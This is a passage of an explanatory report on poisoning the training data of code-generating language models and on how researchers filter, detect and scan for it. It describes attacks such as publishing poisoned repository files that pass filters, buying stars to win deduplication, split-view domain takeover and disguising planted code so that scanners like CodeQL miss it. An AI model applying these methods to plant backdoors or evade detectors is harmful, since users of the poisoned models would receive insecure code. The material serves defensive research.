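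Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on poisoned pages that had passed every filter. Poison made of a trigger and random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, so an attacker would need to plant about eighty times as many to get the same number through. But claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. When the poison was a harmful answer with a trigger attached, the answer survived in 70.0% of documents and the trigger in only 6.7%.

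If a developer had a model rewrite code in the same way, an odd trigger comment would probably disappear too, but an unsafe call might well stay, because a faithful rewrite preserves what the program does. Rewriting could therefore defend better against backdoors than against triggerless poisoning, though this experiment did not include code.

Poisoned data in the corpus may have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one brand over a rival. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning on chat and safety examples, the poisoned model preferred it in 54.0% of tests and the clean model in 51.3%.

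### Why a repository is easier to poison

The 0.13% figure doesn't carry over to code, because someone who publishes a repository controls every file in it.

| Condition | Comment on a random web page | Python file in the attacker's own public repository |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can place the text | 3.4% | Always |
| The text reaches the raw data | 71.9% | Whenever the archive has copied the repository |
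| The text passes the filters | 5.5% | Almost 99%, if it fares like other deduplicated Python files in The Stack v2 |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need to publish about 253 varied Python files for 250 to remain in the corpus. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the archive has copied the repository, and other developers may choose their sources more strictly. It also doesn't show whether 250 files would be enough to plant a coding backdoor. But this approach clearly takes far less effort than posting comments. Someone who writes the whole file can also run the published filters themselves and revise the file until it passes, whereas revising a comment did little good in Graf's experiment because the rest of the page stayed the same.

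The nearest equivalent of a web comment is a message in a GitHub issue, a discussion thread where users report bugs. The Stack v2 includes about 11 billion tokens of these threads. Lozhkov and colleagues removed bots by searching usernames for certain keywords, which catches bots whose usernames identify them as bots. They also treated the number of participants as a sign of quality and kept conversations between two or more users, though anyone with two accounts can produce such a conversation.

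### People who poison openly

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that uses hidden links on websites to lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty code. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. It is unknown how many websites have joined or whether any model has learned from the code.

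Source selection is probably the best defence here. A team that takes its code from an archive of repositories won't follow hidden links on a blog, though a general web crawl might. Filters for web text usually include a list of blocked addresses, which should help as long as the faulty code comes from a small number of servers.

The wider movement has grown since then. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), a Reddit forum about poisoning AI has gained 46,000 followers since January. The article's main example is a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that wrongly reported that President Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on pages found at the time of the search, so this doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a training set. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that filtering makes large companies' models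 hard to poison, and that the damage may instead fall on narrower systems, such as those used in hospitals and banks, which often have fewer checks.

*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FunPoison, a tool for code owners who don't want models trained on their code. It inserts short code fragments that run with the rest of a program but have no side effects. The program still compiles and works, but a model trained on such code gets worse at writing code. In the paper's experiments, altering 10% of a dataset was enough to cause this.

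For a public crawl, 10% is an enormous amount, about 65 million of the 654 million files that Lozhkov and colleagues scanned. FunPoison may therefore protect a company if somebody copies its whole code collection and trains on it, but it can't do much for the hobbyist with the web shop.

Xiao and colleagues also report that FunPoison withstands detection, rewriting, static analysis and automatic formatting. If so, an attacker might be able to use similar methods to hide harmful code from the same defences, and rewriting may be a weaker safeguard for code than Graf's results for web text suggest.

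### When a listed source changes hands

A developer can check a source carefully and still train on different data if the source's contents change after the check. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or legally risky, so each user downloads the images later. When a domain name's registration expires, anybody can buy it and put different images at the listed addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who trains on it see different data.

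They studied ten such datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total. They bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the images, but sent back only an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

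To test whether an attacker could benefit from controlling so little data, the team trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) replaced. The model misclassified the attacker's chosen image in 60% of trials.

Content hashes solve this problem. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash with each address, and the downloader discards any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers. But harmless changes also cause a mismatch. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched, because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest.

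Code suffers much less from this drawback because a particular version of a source file has no reason to change. Lozhkov and colleagues downloaded files from a fixed snapshot of the Software Heritage archive and published their identifiers, which the archive derives from each file's contents. Someone who later takes over one of the GitHub accounts therefore can't change what those identifiers refer to. A dataset that lists only repository names and leaves users to fetch the current version has the same weakness as the image datasets.

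A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer listed it. If the file was already poisoned then, the hash will still match and the snapshot will contain the poisoned file.

Carlini and colleagues also studied attackers who control a page for only a few minutes. Volunteers soon undo most vandalism on Wikipedia, but many developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. Wikipedia copies the articles in order, so an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within half an hour, and make a malicious edit just before. The edit stays in the copy even if volunteers soon remove it from the site. The team estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who tried.

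"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed two ways to protect Wikipedia's snapshots from malicious edits. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a badly timed edit. A more thorough remedy is for Wikipedia to hold each copy for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Holding copies for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

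Waiting before collecting code helps if somebody is likely to notice a malicious change in the meantime. When an intruder alters a busy project, its maintainers may find out within days, and a model developer who waits can leave the altered version out. Waiting a month achieves nothing if the attacker owns the repository, because nobody will undo the change. The Stack v2 leaves out a malicious change that maintainers undo before the snapshot, but a corpus built from a project's whole history would still include it, just as it would include a password that a hobbyist committed and later deleted.

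### Stars and trusted sources

A developer can also admit only popular projects, such as those with a minimum number of stars. But stars can be bought, so this only makes an attack more expensive, and an attacker who has bought stars for one repository can put hundreds of files in it. Limiting the number of files taken from each repository would force the attacker to buy stars for more repositories. The Stack v2's sampling of pull requests works a little like this, though the aim was variety.

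The Stack v2 uses stars and forks (copies of a project made by other users) to choose which near-duplicate file to keep. If an attacker copies a well-known project and changes one call, the original has more stars, so deduplication removes the altered copy. But an attacker who copies a little-known project could outrank the real author by buying a few hundred stars, and deduplication would then discard the clean file and keep the poisoned one.

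A list of trusted sources is stricter. Lozhkov and colleagues used one for part of their documentation, including Mozilla's reference pages for web developers and the Linux kernel manuals. Such a list keeps out code from throwaway accounts and repositories with bought stars. It would also keep out most of GitHub, including much of the code in rare programming languages, so it suits a small fine-tuning set better than a pretraining corpus.

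Attackers can also take over trusted sources. Carlini and colleagues point to attackers who bought expired domains to take over the associated email addresses. Someone who controls a maintainer's email address may be able to reset the password to the maintainer's GitHub account, and would then inherit the project's stars, history and place on the list. Fixed snapshots protect the versions a developer collected before the takeover, but for later versions the developer depends on somebody noticing the intruder.

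For the open web, Carlini and colleagues also suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. For code, a developer could count how many unrelated projects use a certain call before deduplication removes the copies. An attacker would then need many convincing projects instead of one. But the test measures how common a habit is, so common insecure habits, such as the hobbyist's way of building a database query, would pass easily.

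## Filtering insecure code out of the training set

A developer has to examine the code itself to remove accidental flaws such as the hobbyist's database query. There are millions of functions to check, so the developer has to use static analysis.

### How a static analyser flags a function

Here are two ways to look up a customer in Python:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
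db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The first line, the hobbyist's, is open to SQL injection. In the second, the question mark is a placeholder, and the database treats the text that fills it only as a name.

Bandit, an analyser for Python, parses a program into a tree of its parts, such as function calls and their arguments, and then runs checks on the tree. A check for SQL injection could look for any call that runs a database command made by joining text to a variable. This check would flag the first line and pass the second.

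An analyser can miss a flaw that is spread across a program. If the hobbyist's code builds the query in one function and runs it in another, a scan that checks each function separately may find nothing wrong with either.

### An experiment with 4.4 million functions

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing flagged code from the training data makes a model write better code. They started with Python files from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and extracted functions that had a written description. After cleaning, they had 4,413,130 functions for training and 551,641 for testing.

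Semgrep, an analyser that compares code with a library of patterns, scanned the training functions using 686 rules, 582 of them about security. It flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98%, and found syntax errors in another 37,253.

More than half of the flagged issues were lapses in good practice that had little to do with security, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. Only about 20% of the flagged functions had a security issue. That is roughly 44,000 functions, or 1% of the training set. The most common security issue was unsafe deserialisation, in which a program turns stored data back into working objects in a way that can run an attacker's code. SQL injection was also among the top five.

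The team then fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 1.3 billion parameters. It trained one copy on all the functions and the other on the set without the flagged and broken ones. Both copies wrote code for the same 551,641 descriptions. The counts of security issues in the table are calculated from the shares in the paper. HumanEval has 164 programming problems.

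| | Before fine-tuning | Full training set | Cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Issues of all kinds | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data did not noticeably harm the model's ability to write working code, since a one-point difference on HumanEval could easily be due to chance. Total issues fell by 69%, but security issues fell by only 45%. About two thirds of the overall drop came from maintainability issues, such as an "if" statement whose two branches do the same thing.

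Even some of the security issues may be harmless. In one example, the description called for a hashed column made from a vehicle's listing ID. The model trained on the full set used MD5, an old hash function, while the model trained on the cleaned set used the stronger SHA-256. Semgrep flagged MD5 because it is unsuitable for digital signatures, but Semgrep cannot detect whether anyone's security depends on this column.

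The cleaned model still produced about 2,760 security issues, although Semgrep had found none in its fine-tuning data. Many of these issues probably come from pretraining, which the experiment did not change. DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from 2 trillion tokens, most of them code. Filtering the pretraining data as well might help more, but would require training a model from scratch.

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a similar experiment on a much smaller scale. They scanned 113,811 Python functions with Bandit and removed the 6,965 it flagged, about 6%. They trained one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on the full set and another on the filtered set. They then gave both five tasks that often lead to insecure code.

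On three of the tasks, neither model wrote anything usable. When asked for a function that runs a shell command, for instance, the model trained on the full set repeated the same two lines 54 times. On a fourth task, both models read data from a file safely. The models differed in security only on the fifth, a database lookup, where the unfiltered model pasted the username into the query and the filtered model used placeholders. Neither query worked as written. Xia and Alalfi describe their evidence as weak, and one pair of broken queries adds almost nothing to the larger experiment.

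### When one scanner does both jobs

The main weakness of "Quality In, Quality Out" is that it used Semgrep both to select the training data and to evaluate the results. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's flags by hand and found 97.75% of them correct, so its precision is high. They did not check the functions that Semgrep did not flag, so its recall is unknown.

Suppose Semgrep recognises only half of the ways to write a SQL injection. Filtering would remove those from the training data and leave the rest. A model trained on the filtered data might then write the unrecognised kinds as often as before, or more often, and Semgrep scans would still show a large improvement. Scanners do miss some unsafe code, such as the disguised calls in CodeBreaker.

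A developer who only wants to eliminate Semgrep's flags can more easily run Semgrep on every suggestion the model makes. That would catch the 2.16% of functions that are still flagged after cleaning. Filtering the training data reduces the number of warnings and helps programmers who never run a scanner. But it would be much more useful if the model learned to write safe code in general, including where Semgrep has no rule. Testing for that requires an evaluation method other than Semgrep.

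Estimates of how much scanners miss vary widely. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared several tools with human experts on programs written by language models. In one set of programs, CodeQL's rate of secure verdicts was 34 percentage points higher than the experts'. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) inspected 291 programs that CodeQL had passed and found all of them secure. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the test scenarios in *Secure-Instruct* came from CodeQL's own examples, so CodeQL had rules for the flaws those scenarios were likely to produce.

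### Learning from repairs

Deleting a flawed function also throws away information. The two database lookups above differ only slightly, and a model that sees them side by side, with one marked as unsafe, can learn what makes it unsafe. SafeCoder, an earlier method that Li's team and other researchers use for comparison, trains models on real vulnerabilities and their fixes, and penalises them for producing the vulnerable version. Good examples are scarce, though, and SafeCoder's creators ended up with only 465 after searching 145 million code changes.

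Secure-Instruct has language models write the examples instead. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet descriptions of known weaknesses from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, and used them in two ways:

- For the first dataset, the models wrote 1,560 deliberately vulnerable programs, of which two static analysers both confirmed 475. The models then repaired these, and after further checks the team had 856 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code.
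- For the second, the models wrote secure code directly. This produced 15,600 programs that both analysers passed.

Generating all the secure code cost about $224.

The larger, secure-only dataset gave better results than the paired dataset, but the two did about equally well when the team cut the secure-only dataset to about the same size. For CodeLlama-7B, CodeQL classified 64.4% of the output as secure after training on pairs and 61.9% after training on secure code alone. For StarCoder-1B, the figures were 63.4% and 66.2%. This suggests that pairs have no special advantage, although the team also used a different training method for each dataset, which may have affected the results.

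Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, combined repairs with reinforcement learning. They first trained models to find and repair real vulnerabilities, mostly in the languages C and C++. Next, the models wrote programs of their own, and a second language model, the teacher, reviewed the results. The training procedure, called SRCode, gives each token its own reward:

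token reward = ordinary reward + α (if the teacher marked the token as part of a secure measure) − P/L (if the program has a vulnerability)

Here α is a fixed bonus, P is a penalty that grows with the number and severity of vulnerabilities, and L is the program's length in tokens. In the database lookup, the placeholder might receive the bonus. A single score for the whole program would not identify which part made it safe. The drawback is that the model can learn only what the teacher recognises as secure.

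Both papers also used CWEval, a benchmark that runs the model's code against test cases instead of relying on a scanner. The next table compares its results with those from static-analysis benchmarks. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training. The Secure-Instruct figures come from the secure-only dataset, and the last column for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B covers only C and C++.

| Model | Training | Secure, according to a scanner | Secure and working, according to tests |
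|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | SafeCoder | 47.6 → 60.6 | 8.9 → 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B | SafeCoder | 51.5 → 60.4 | 12.5 → 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SafeCoder | 75.9 → 87.2 | 28.9 → 19.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Secure-Instruct | 47.6 → 69.8 | 8.9 → 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Secure-Instruct | 51.5 → 66.4 | 12.5 → 18.3 |
| CodeGen2-7B | Secure-Instruct | 48.8 → 57.0 | 7.4 → 7.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | Secure-Instruct | 55.4 → 67.5 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
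| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SRCode | 75.9 → 88.7 | 28.9 → 38.5 |

Every model improved by at least 8 percentage points when measured by the scanners. On the tests, however, all three models trained with SafeCoder got worse, and two of the four trained with Secure-Instruct barely changed. The tests also require working code, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. On the tests' security measure alone, StarCoder-1B fell from 16.2% to 15.5% after Secure-Instruct training, while its scanner result improved by 12 points.

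The scanners' blind spots may not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of benchmark set different tasks and CWEval's specifications are more complex. Still, these results are a good reason to doubt any improvement measured only by a scanner, including the 45% fall in security issues in Improta's experiment, since HumanEval checks whether code works but not whether it is safe.

SRCode did well on both measures, but its gain in the tests, from 28.9% to 38.5%, is probably only five more tasks. Nearly all the C and C++ scores in the paper are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the benchmark has 52 tasks in those languages. The token rewards seem to matter. When Quan and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without them, on a model that had already learned to find and repair flaws, its score fell from 32.7% to 30.8%. With the token rewards, it rose to 38.5%.

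### Can a model repair what it has never seen?

Programmers also ask coding models to review and repair code, and a model may be bad at this if its training data contains only good examples. None of these experiments tests a model trained only on secure code, because every model had already seen plenty of insecure code in pretraining. But Mou and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on only secure code affects a model's repair skills.

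They used Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and had language models write 1,200 programs for fine-tuning. To select secure ones, they used VC-Judge, a language model that they had trained to recognise vulnerabilities. They then tested the fine-tuned model on three tasks:

- completing 54 programs in which it would be easy to introduce a particular flaw
- repairing 477 vulnerable programs, with the type of flaw given
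- completing code in CyberSecEval, a separate benchmark from Meta

| Fine-tuning data | Secure completions | Successful repairs | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.59% | 42.98% | 23.43% |
| Secure code | 62.96% | 24.53% | 26.29% |
| Secure code and 400 examples of finding vulnerabilities | 64.81% | 32.91% | 35.43% |
| The same and 8,000 general instructions | 59.26% | 36.06% | 37.71% |
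| Ordinary code exercises, not checked for security | 40.74% | 6.08% | 29.14% |

After training on secure code, the model completed 34 of the 54 programs securely, up from 23, but it repaired only 117 of the 477 vulnerable programs, down from 205. The improvement in completions has the same weakness as Improta's result, because VC-Judge both selected the training data and scored the output. On CyberSecEval, which VC-Judge did not score, the gain was less than 3 points.

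The model probably lost its repair skills because it spent its fine-tuning on writing new code and got worse at everything else. The lack of insecure code is a doubtful cause, since the ordinary exercises in the last row of the table had not gone through any security check, yet they damaged repair far more. Adding general instructions unrelated to vulnerabilities partly restored repair, which also suggests that the focus on writing new code was responsible.

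Examples of insecure code help when they are labeled. Training on just 400 examples of finding vulnerabilities restored nearly half of the lost repair ability and added 9 points on CyberSecEval. Quan and colleagues trained their three main models only on finding and repairing flaws, and all three also got better at writing secure code. CodeLlama-7B, for example, went from 13.5% to 26.9% on the C and C++ tasks in CWEval.

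A developer probably shouldn't delete every piece of insecure code that a scanner finds. Such code does harm when it appears in the training data as an ordinary example to imitate, but it can be useful in a set of labelled flaws and repairs. A few hundred of these labelled examples may help a lot.

High scores on tests of whether models recognise insecure code can also be misleading. In Mou's detection test, Qwen1.5-14B-chat and ChatGLM3-6B both found all the vulnerable programs (100% recall) and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.64%. But 477 of the 531 programs were vulnerable, so a model that called every program vulnerable would get the same scores.

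### How often models write insecure code

The share of insecure code depends heavily on what people ask for. In a well-known early test, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs written with GitHub Copilot. Mou and colleagues tested 20 models on 324 code-completion scenarios, including the 54 above, and judged between 21% and 44% of the results insecure, depending on the model, with GPT-4o at 27%. Both tests used situations that invite a particular flaw, such as a database lookup, so their results are weak evidence about everyday programming. Improta's descriptions came from ordinary projects, and Semgrep found fewer than one security issue per 100 functions even for the model trained on uncleaned data, though it will have missed some.

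*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that covers more recent models. Each question contains two versions of a real function, from before and after a security fix, and the model has to choose one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. When the question did not mention security, GPT-5.4 scored 0.866 on C and C++ code and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.864. Mistral Large 2512 scored lowest of the 14 models, at 0.480. Two models built for coding, Codestral 2508 and Qwen3 Coder Next, scored only 0.680 and 0.644.

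Asking for the more secure version raised the average score on C and C++ from 0.756 to 0.777. This small gain suggests that most wrong choices came from failing to see the flaw, and that a security reminder in the prompt won't fix much.

The scores may overstate the models' ability, since the fixes are public and some may have been in the training data. They also measure recognition, so they don't show how often GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 writes vulnerable code. Damie and colleagues argue that a model that can't pick out the secure version of a function is unlikely to write one. But a model that can pick it out may still omit a necessary check when it writes the function itself.

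## Detecting deliberate poisoning before and after training

A scanner can remove a planted file only if it can detect the flaw inside, and an attacker can run the same scanner before publishing. Researchers have therefore also looked for traces that poisoned data leaves in a model. Two well-known methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, examine the internal activations of a model already trained on the suspect data. The developer then removes the samples that look poisoned and retrains the model on the rest.

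### Three ways to search a dataset

A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Texts the model handles in similar ways have similar representations. If every poisoned sample contains the same trigger, the model should learn to treat those samples alike, and their representations should differ from those of clean samples in the same direction.

Spectral signatures, which researchers first used on image classifiers, search for that direction in four steps:

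1. Run every training sample x through the trained model and record its representation, R(x).
2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, R̄, from each one.
3. Put the centred representations into a matrix, one row per sample, and use a standard technique called singular value decomposition to find the top singular vector, v. This is the direction along which the samples vary most.
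4. Score each sample by its squared projection onto that direction, and treat the highest-scoring samples as poisoned.

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose each representation had only two numbers, with 95 clean samples scattered evenly within one unit of (0, 0) and five poisoned samples at (10, 0). The average is about (0.5, 0), and the top singular vector points along the first axis. Each poisoned sample scores 9.5², or about 90, while no clean sample scores much more than 2.

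Real representations have hundreds of numbers, and code varies in many ways unrelated to poisoning. The direction of greatest variation might only separate web code from mathematical code, so a later version of the method, adapted for code, uses several of the top singular vectors instead of one.

Activation clustering tries to find poisoned samples using the activations in the model's last hidden layer, the numbers it computes just before its output. The output should depend on the text's meaning for a clean sample and on the trigger for a poisoned one, so their activations should differ. The developer compresses each sample's activations to a few numbers and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the samples into two groups, one of which should contain the poison. The algorithm produces two groups even if no samples are poisoned.

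The third method, static analysis with a scanner such as Semgrep, doesn't need a trained model. It can't tell a planted flaw from an accidental one, but a developer cleaning a dataset usually wants to remove both.

### A test on poison without a trigger

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both work best when the poisoned samples share an unusual feature, such as a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested all three methods on poisoned samples without a trigger. The training set had 1,200 Python samples, each pairing an English description with code that implemented it. Poisoned samples kept the original description but replaced the code with an insecure version that did the same job. Improta raised the share of poisoned samples in steps from 0% to 20% and trained three small models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, on each mixture.

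The formula for the F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the results for Semgrep and for spectral signatures on CodeT5+, the model on which spectral signatures did best. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated scores of a "detector" that flags every sample.

| Detector | Precision, 5% poison | Recall, 5% poison | F1, 5% poison | Precision, 20% poison | Recall, 20% poison | F1, 20% poison |
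|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Semgrep | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Flag everything | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Activation clustering's best F1 score was 0.40, on AST-T5 with 20% of the training data poisoned, a share Improta calls unrealistically high. Even at that share, spectral signatures scored barely higher than flagging every sample as poisoned would, and activation clustering did only a little better.

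The F1 for spectral signatures rose from 0.19 to 0.34, but recall stayed at about a quarter, so the rise doesn't show that the method got better at finding poison. The figures fit a detector that flags about 120 of the 1,200 samples however many are poisoned, so its precision rises when more of the samples are poisoned. At 5% poison, it caught about 17 of the 60 poisoned samples, while 120 samples chosen at random would have included about six. On CodeBERT, it did no better than chance.

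Clustering was also unstable. On a dataset with no poison, one combination of compression and clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the samples for CodeT5+, and another flagged 1%. A developer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned has no good way to choose between them.

Spectral signatures may have had little chance of detecting the poisoning in this test. Improta took the representations from the encoder, the part of these models that reads the description, and the attack leaves the description unchanged. The method could therefore detect which kinds of task the attacker had chosen, but it had no direct access to the insecure code. The paper also reports how closely the models' output matched reference code, but not how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code. If they had hardly learned the planted behaviour, there was little for either method to find. The models and the dataset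 are also small by current standards, and Improta warns that the results may not carry over to larger ones.

Semgrep's result depends on none of this, since it reads the code directly, and it was clearly the best of the three.

### The same error rates in a large corpus

At 5% poison, Semgrep caught 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 of the 1,140 clean ones. Suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 million functions, 250 of them poisoned, and the scanner makes errors at the same rates:

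- It catches about 146 of the poisoned functions.
- It misses about 104.
- It flags about 700,000 clean functions.

Only about one in 4,800 flagged functions is poisoned. A person spending one minute on each flagged function would need nearly 12,000 hours to check them all.

The developer can delete everything the scanner flags without checking it. This removes 7% of the corpus, which is probably a small loss, since the model in the Semgrep filtering experiment wrote working code about as well after losing 5% of its training functions. When discarding code does little harm, false alarms are tolerable, but misses are not, because the model trains on every function the scanner misses. F1 treats the two errors as equally bad, so it is a poor guide here, and a developer should look at recall first.

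The 104 missed functions might be too few to plant a backdoor, since 100 documents were too few in Souly's experiments. But an attacker who expects the scanner to catch 58% of the poison can publish 600 functions instead of 250, and the scanner will miss about 250 of them.

The false alarms may also do more harm than expected from their 7% rate, because they are concentrated in useful code. With no poison in the dataset, Semgrep wrongly flagged 91 samples. After Improta swapped 240 safe samples for insecure versions, it wrongly flagged only 38. If the rest of the dataset stayed the same, those 240 safe samples caused about 53 of the false alarms, a rate of 22%, compared with 4% for the others. They showed how to do something risky safely, such as running a database query with placeholders, and a model meant to write secure code needs such examples. A developer could add some back from a hand-checked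 set.

### When the attacker knows the detector

The 58% catch rate comes from poison that was not designed to evade Semgrep. In the worst case, an attacker disguises all 250 poisoned functions, and the scanner catches none while the developer still discards 700,000 clean ones.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much planted code several detectors miss when the attacker disguises it. The test used the unsafe template call, with 20 poisoned files (140 for TrojanPuzzle) among 80,000 clean ones. The three versions of CodeBreaker hide the name of the template library in different ways. The table gives the percentage of poisoned files that each detector missed.

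| Detector | Plain view | Covert | TrojanPuzzle | CodeBreaker, library renamed | CodeBreaker, name encoded | CodeBreaker, name built from pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 53 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| A language model as judge | 77 | 83 | 89 | 85 | 67 | 64 |
| K-means clustering | 73 | 67 | 91 | 83 | 77 | 82 |
| Spectral clustering | 91 | 83 | 72 | 88 | 87 | 55 |

(Spectral clustering is a different method from spectral signatures, despite the name.)

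CodeQL missed every poisoned file in four of the six columns. Clustering missed most of them, which is more surprising because all these files contained a trigger, and clustering was supposed to work well on files with triggers. One likely reason is that the poison made up only 0.025% of most of these datasets, hundreds of times less than the 20% at which Improta got the best results. So few files hardly affect how an algorithm divides 80,000. Poison in a real corpus is likely to be at least as sparse.

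### Scanning a finished model

Many companies use a model that someone else trained, and they can't search its training data because they don't have it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, March 2026) presents CodeScan, which tests a model only by giving it prompts and reading what it writes. Yan also led the work on CodeBreaker.

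CodeScan relies on the tendency of a poisoned model to complete the planted code once it has generated the first token, even without the trigger. Since that first token isn't known in advance, CodeScan tries every token in a vocabulary.

Suppose a company wants to check a model for the unsafe template call. It collects 20 ordinary Flask files and cuts each one off just before the page function returns its result. CodeScan adds a candidate token to the end of each file and lets the model continue. With most tokens, the 20 continuations differ from one another. In one of the attacks, however, the planted code opens the template file with Python's "with" statement, so when CodeScan tries the token "with", a poisoned model writes much the same unsafe lines across the files.

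An earlier scanner, BAIT, looks for this agreement token by token, which works poorly for code. If one continuation opens "order.html" and another opens "index.html", BAIT treats them as disagreeing. BAIT can also mistake a clean model's repetition for a planted target. For example, a clean model may list the months of the year every time after the token "month".

CodeScan deals with the two problems in separate steps. First, it parses each line into a syntax tree and replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so that the two template files look the same. It groups the continuations by structure, line by line, and checks whether one group dominates. The largest group must contain more than five continuations and be at least twice the size of the next. If groups of 14, 4 and 2 emerge, the group of 14 passes. If no group passes, CodeScan computes the entropy, a measure of how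 evenly the continuations are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. If H is above 85% of its maximum, the scanner stops following the branch. Otherwise, it follows the two largest groups to the next line. For example, groups of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 continuations put H at 98% of its maximum, so the scanner would stop there.

In the second step, CodeScan uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether the recurring code contains the flaw the company is looking for. A list of months doesn't, so the scanner moves on to the next token. If the code does contain the flaw, CodeScan reports the scanned model as poisoned and shows the code.

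The main tests used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion parameters and built from CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder or StarCoder2. The poisoned models covered both triggered and triggerless attacks. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right planted code in 81. It wrongly flagged two clean models, while BAIT wrongly flagged 19. A scan for one type of flaw took a little under an hour on average, with a limit of six hours. Yan and colleagues report that the scanner also worked on six larger poisoned models, the largest with 34 billion parameters.

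A false alarm matters more here than in a dataset, because it may lead the company to reject a whole model. Two false alarms in 27 clean models is a rate of about 7%. At that rate, a company that scanned 100 models, one of them poisoned, would flag about seven clean models along with the poisoned one. However, the scanner shows the suspicious code, which is only a few lines that a security engineer can read in minutes.

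The tests were narrow in ways that probably helped CodeScan. The poison made up 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, several times the share in the original CodeBreaker experiment. The prompts came from the same collection of files that CodeBreaker uses to check whether its attacks work, so they matched the situations the attacker had in mind. The main tests also covered only three flaws:

- calling the template engine directly, which allows cross-site scripting
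- turning off the check of a website's security certificate, which lets someone in between read or change the traffic
- making a program accept connections on every network interface of a computer, which can expose an internal service to outsiders

A further test covered path traversal and unsafe deserialisation. CodeScan finds only flaws that the company thinks to name, so a clean result for these five would not rule out that someone had planted a weak encryption mode.

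Clean models often write a common form of the third flaw on the list, because tutorials are full of it. The team told GPT-5-mini to ignore that form to avoid false alarms, so an attacker who planted it would escape this version of the scanner. Triggerless poison is hard to detect when it reinforces a flaw that is already common in code from clean models.

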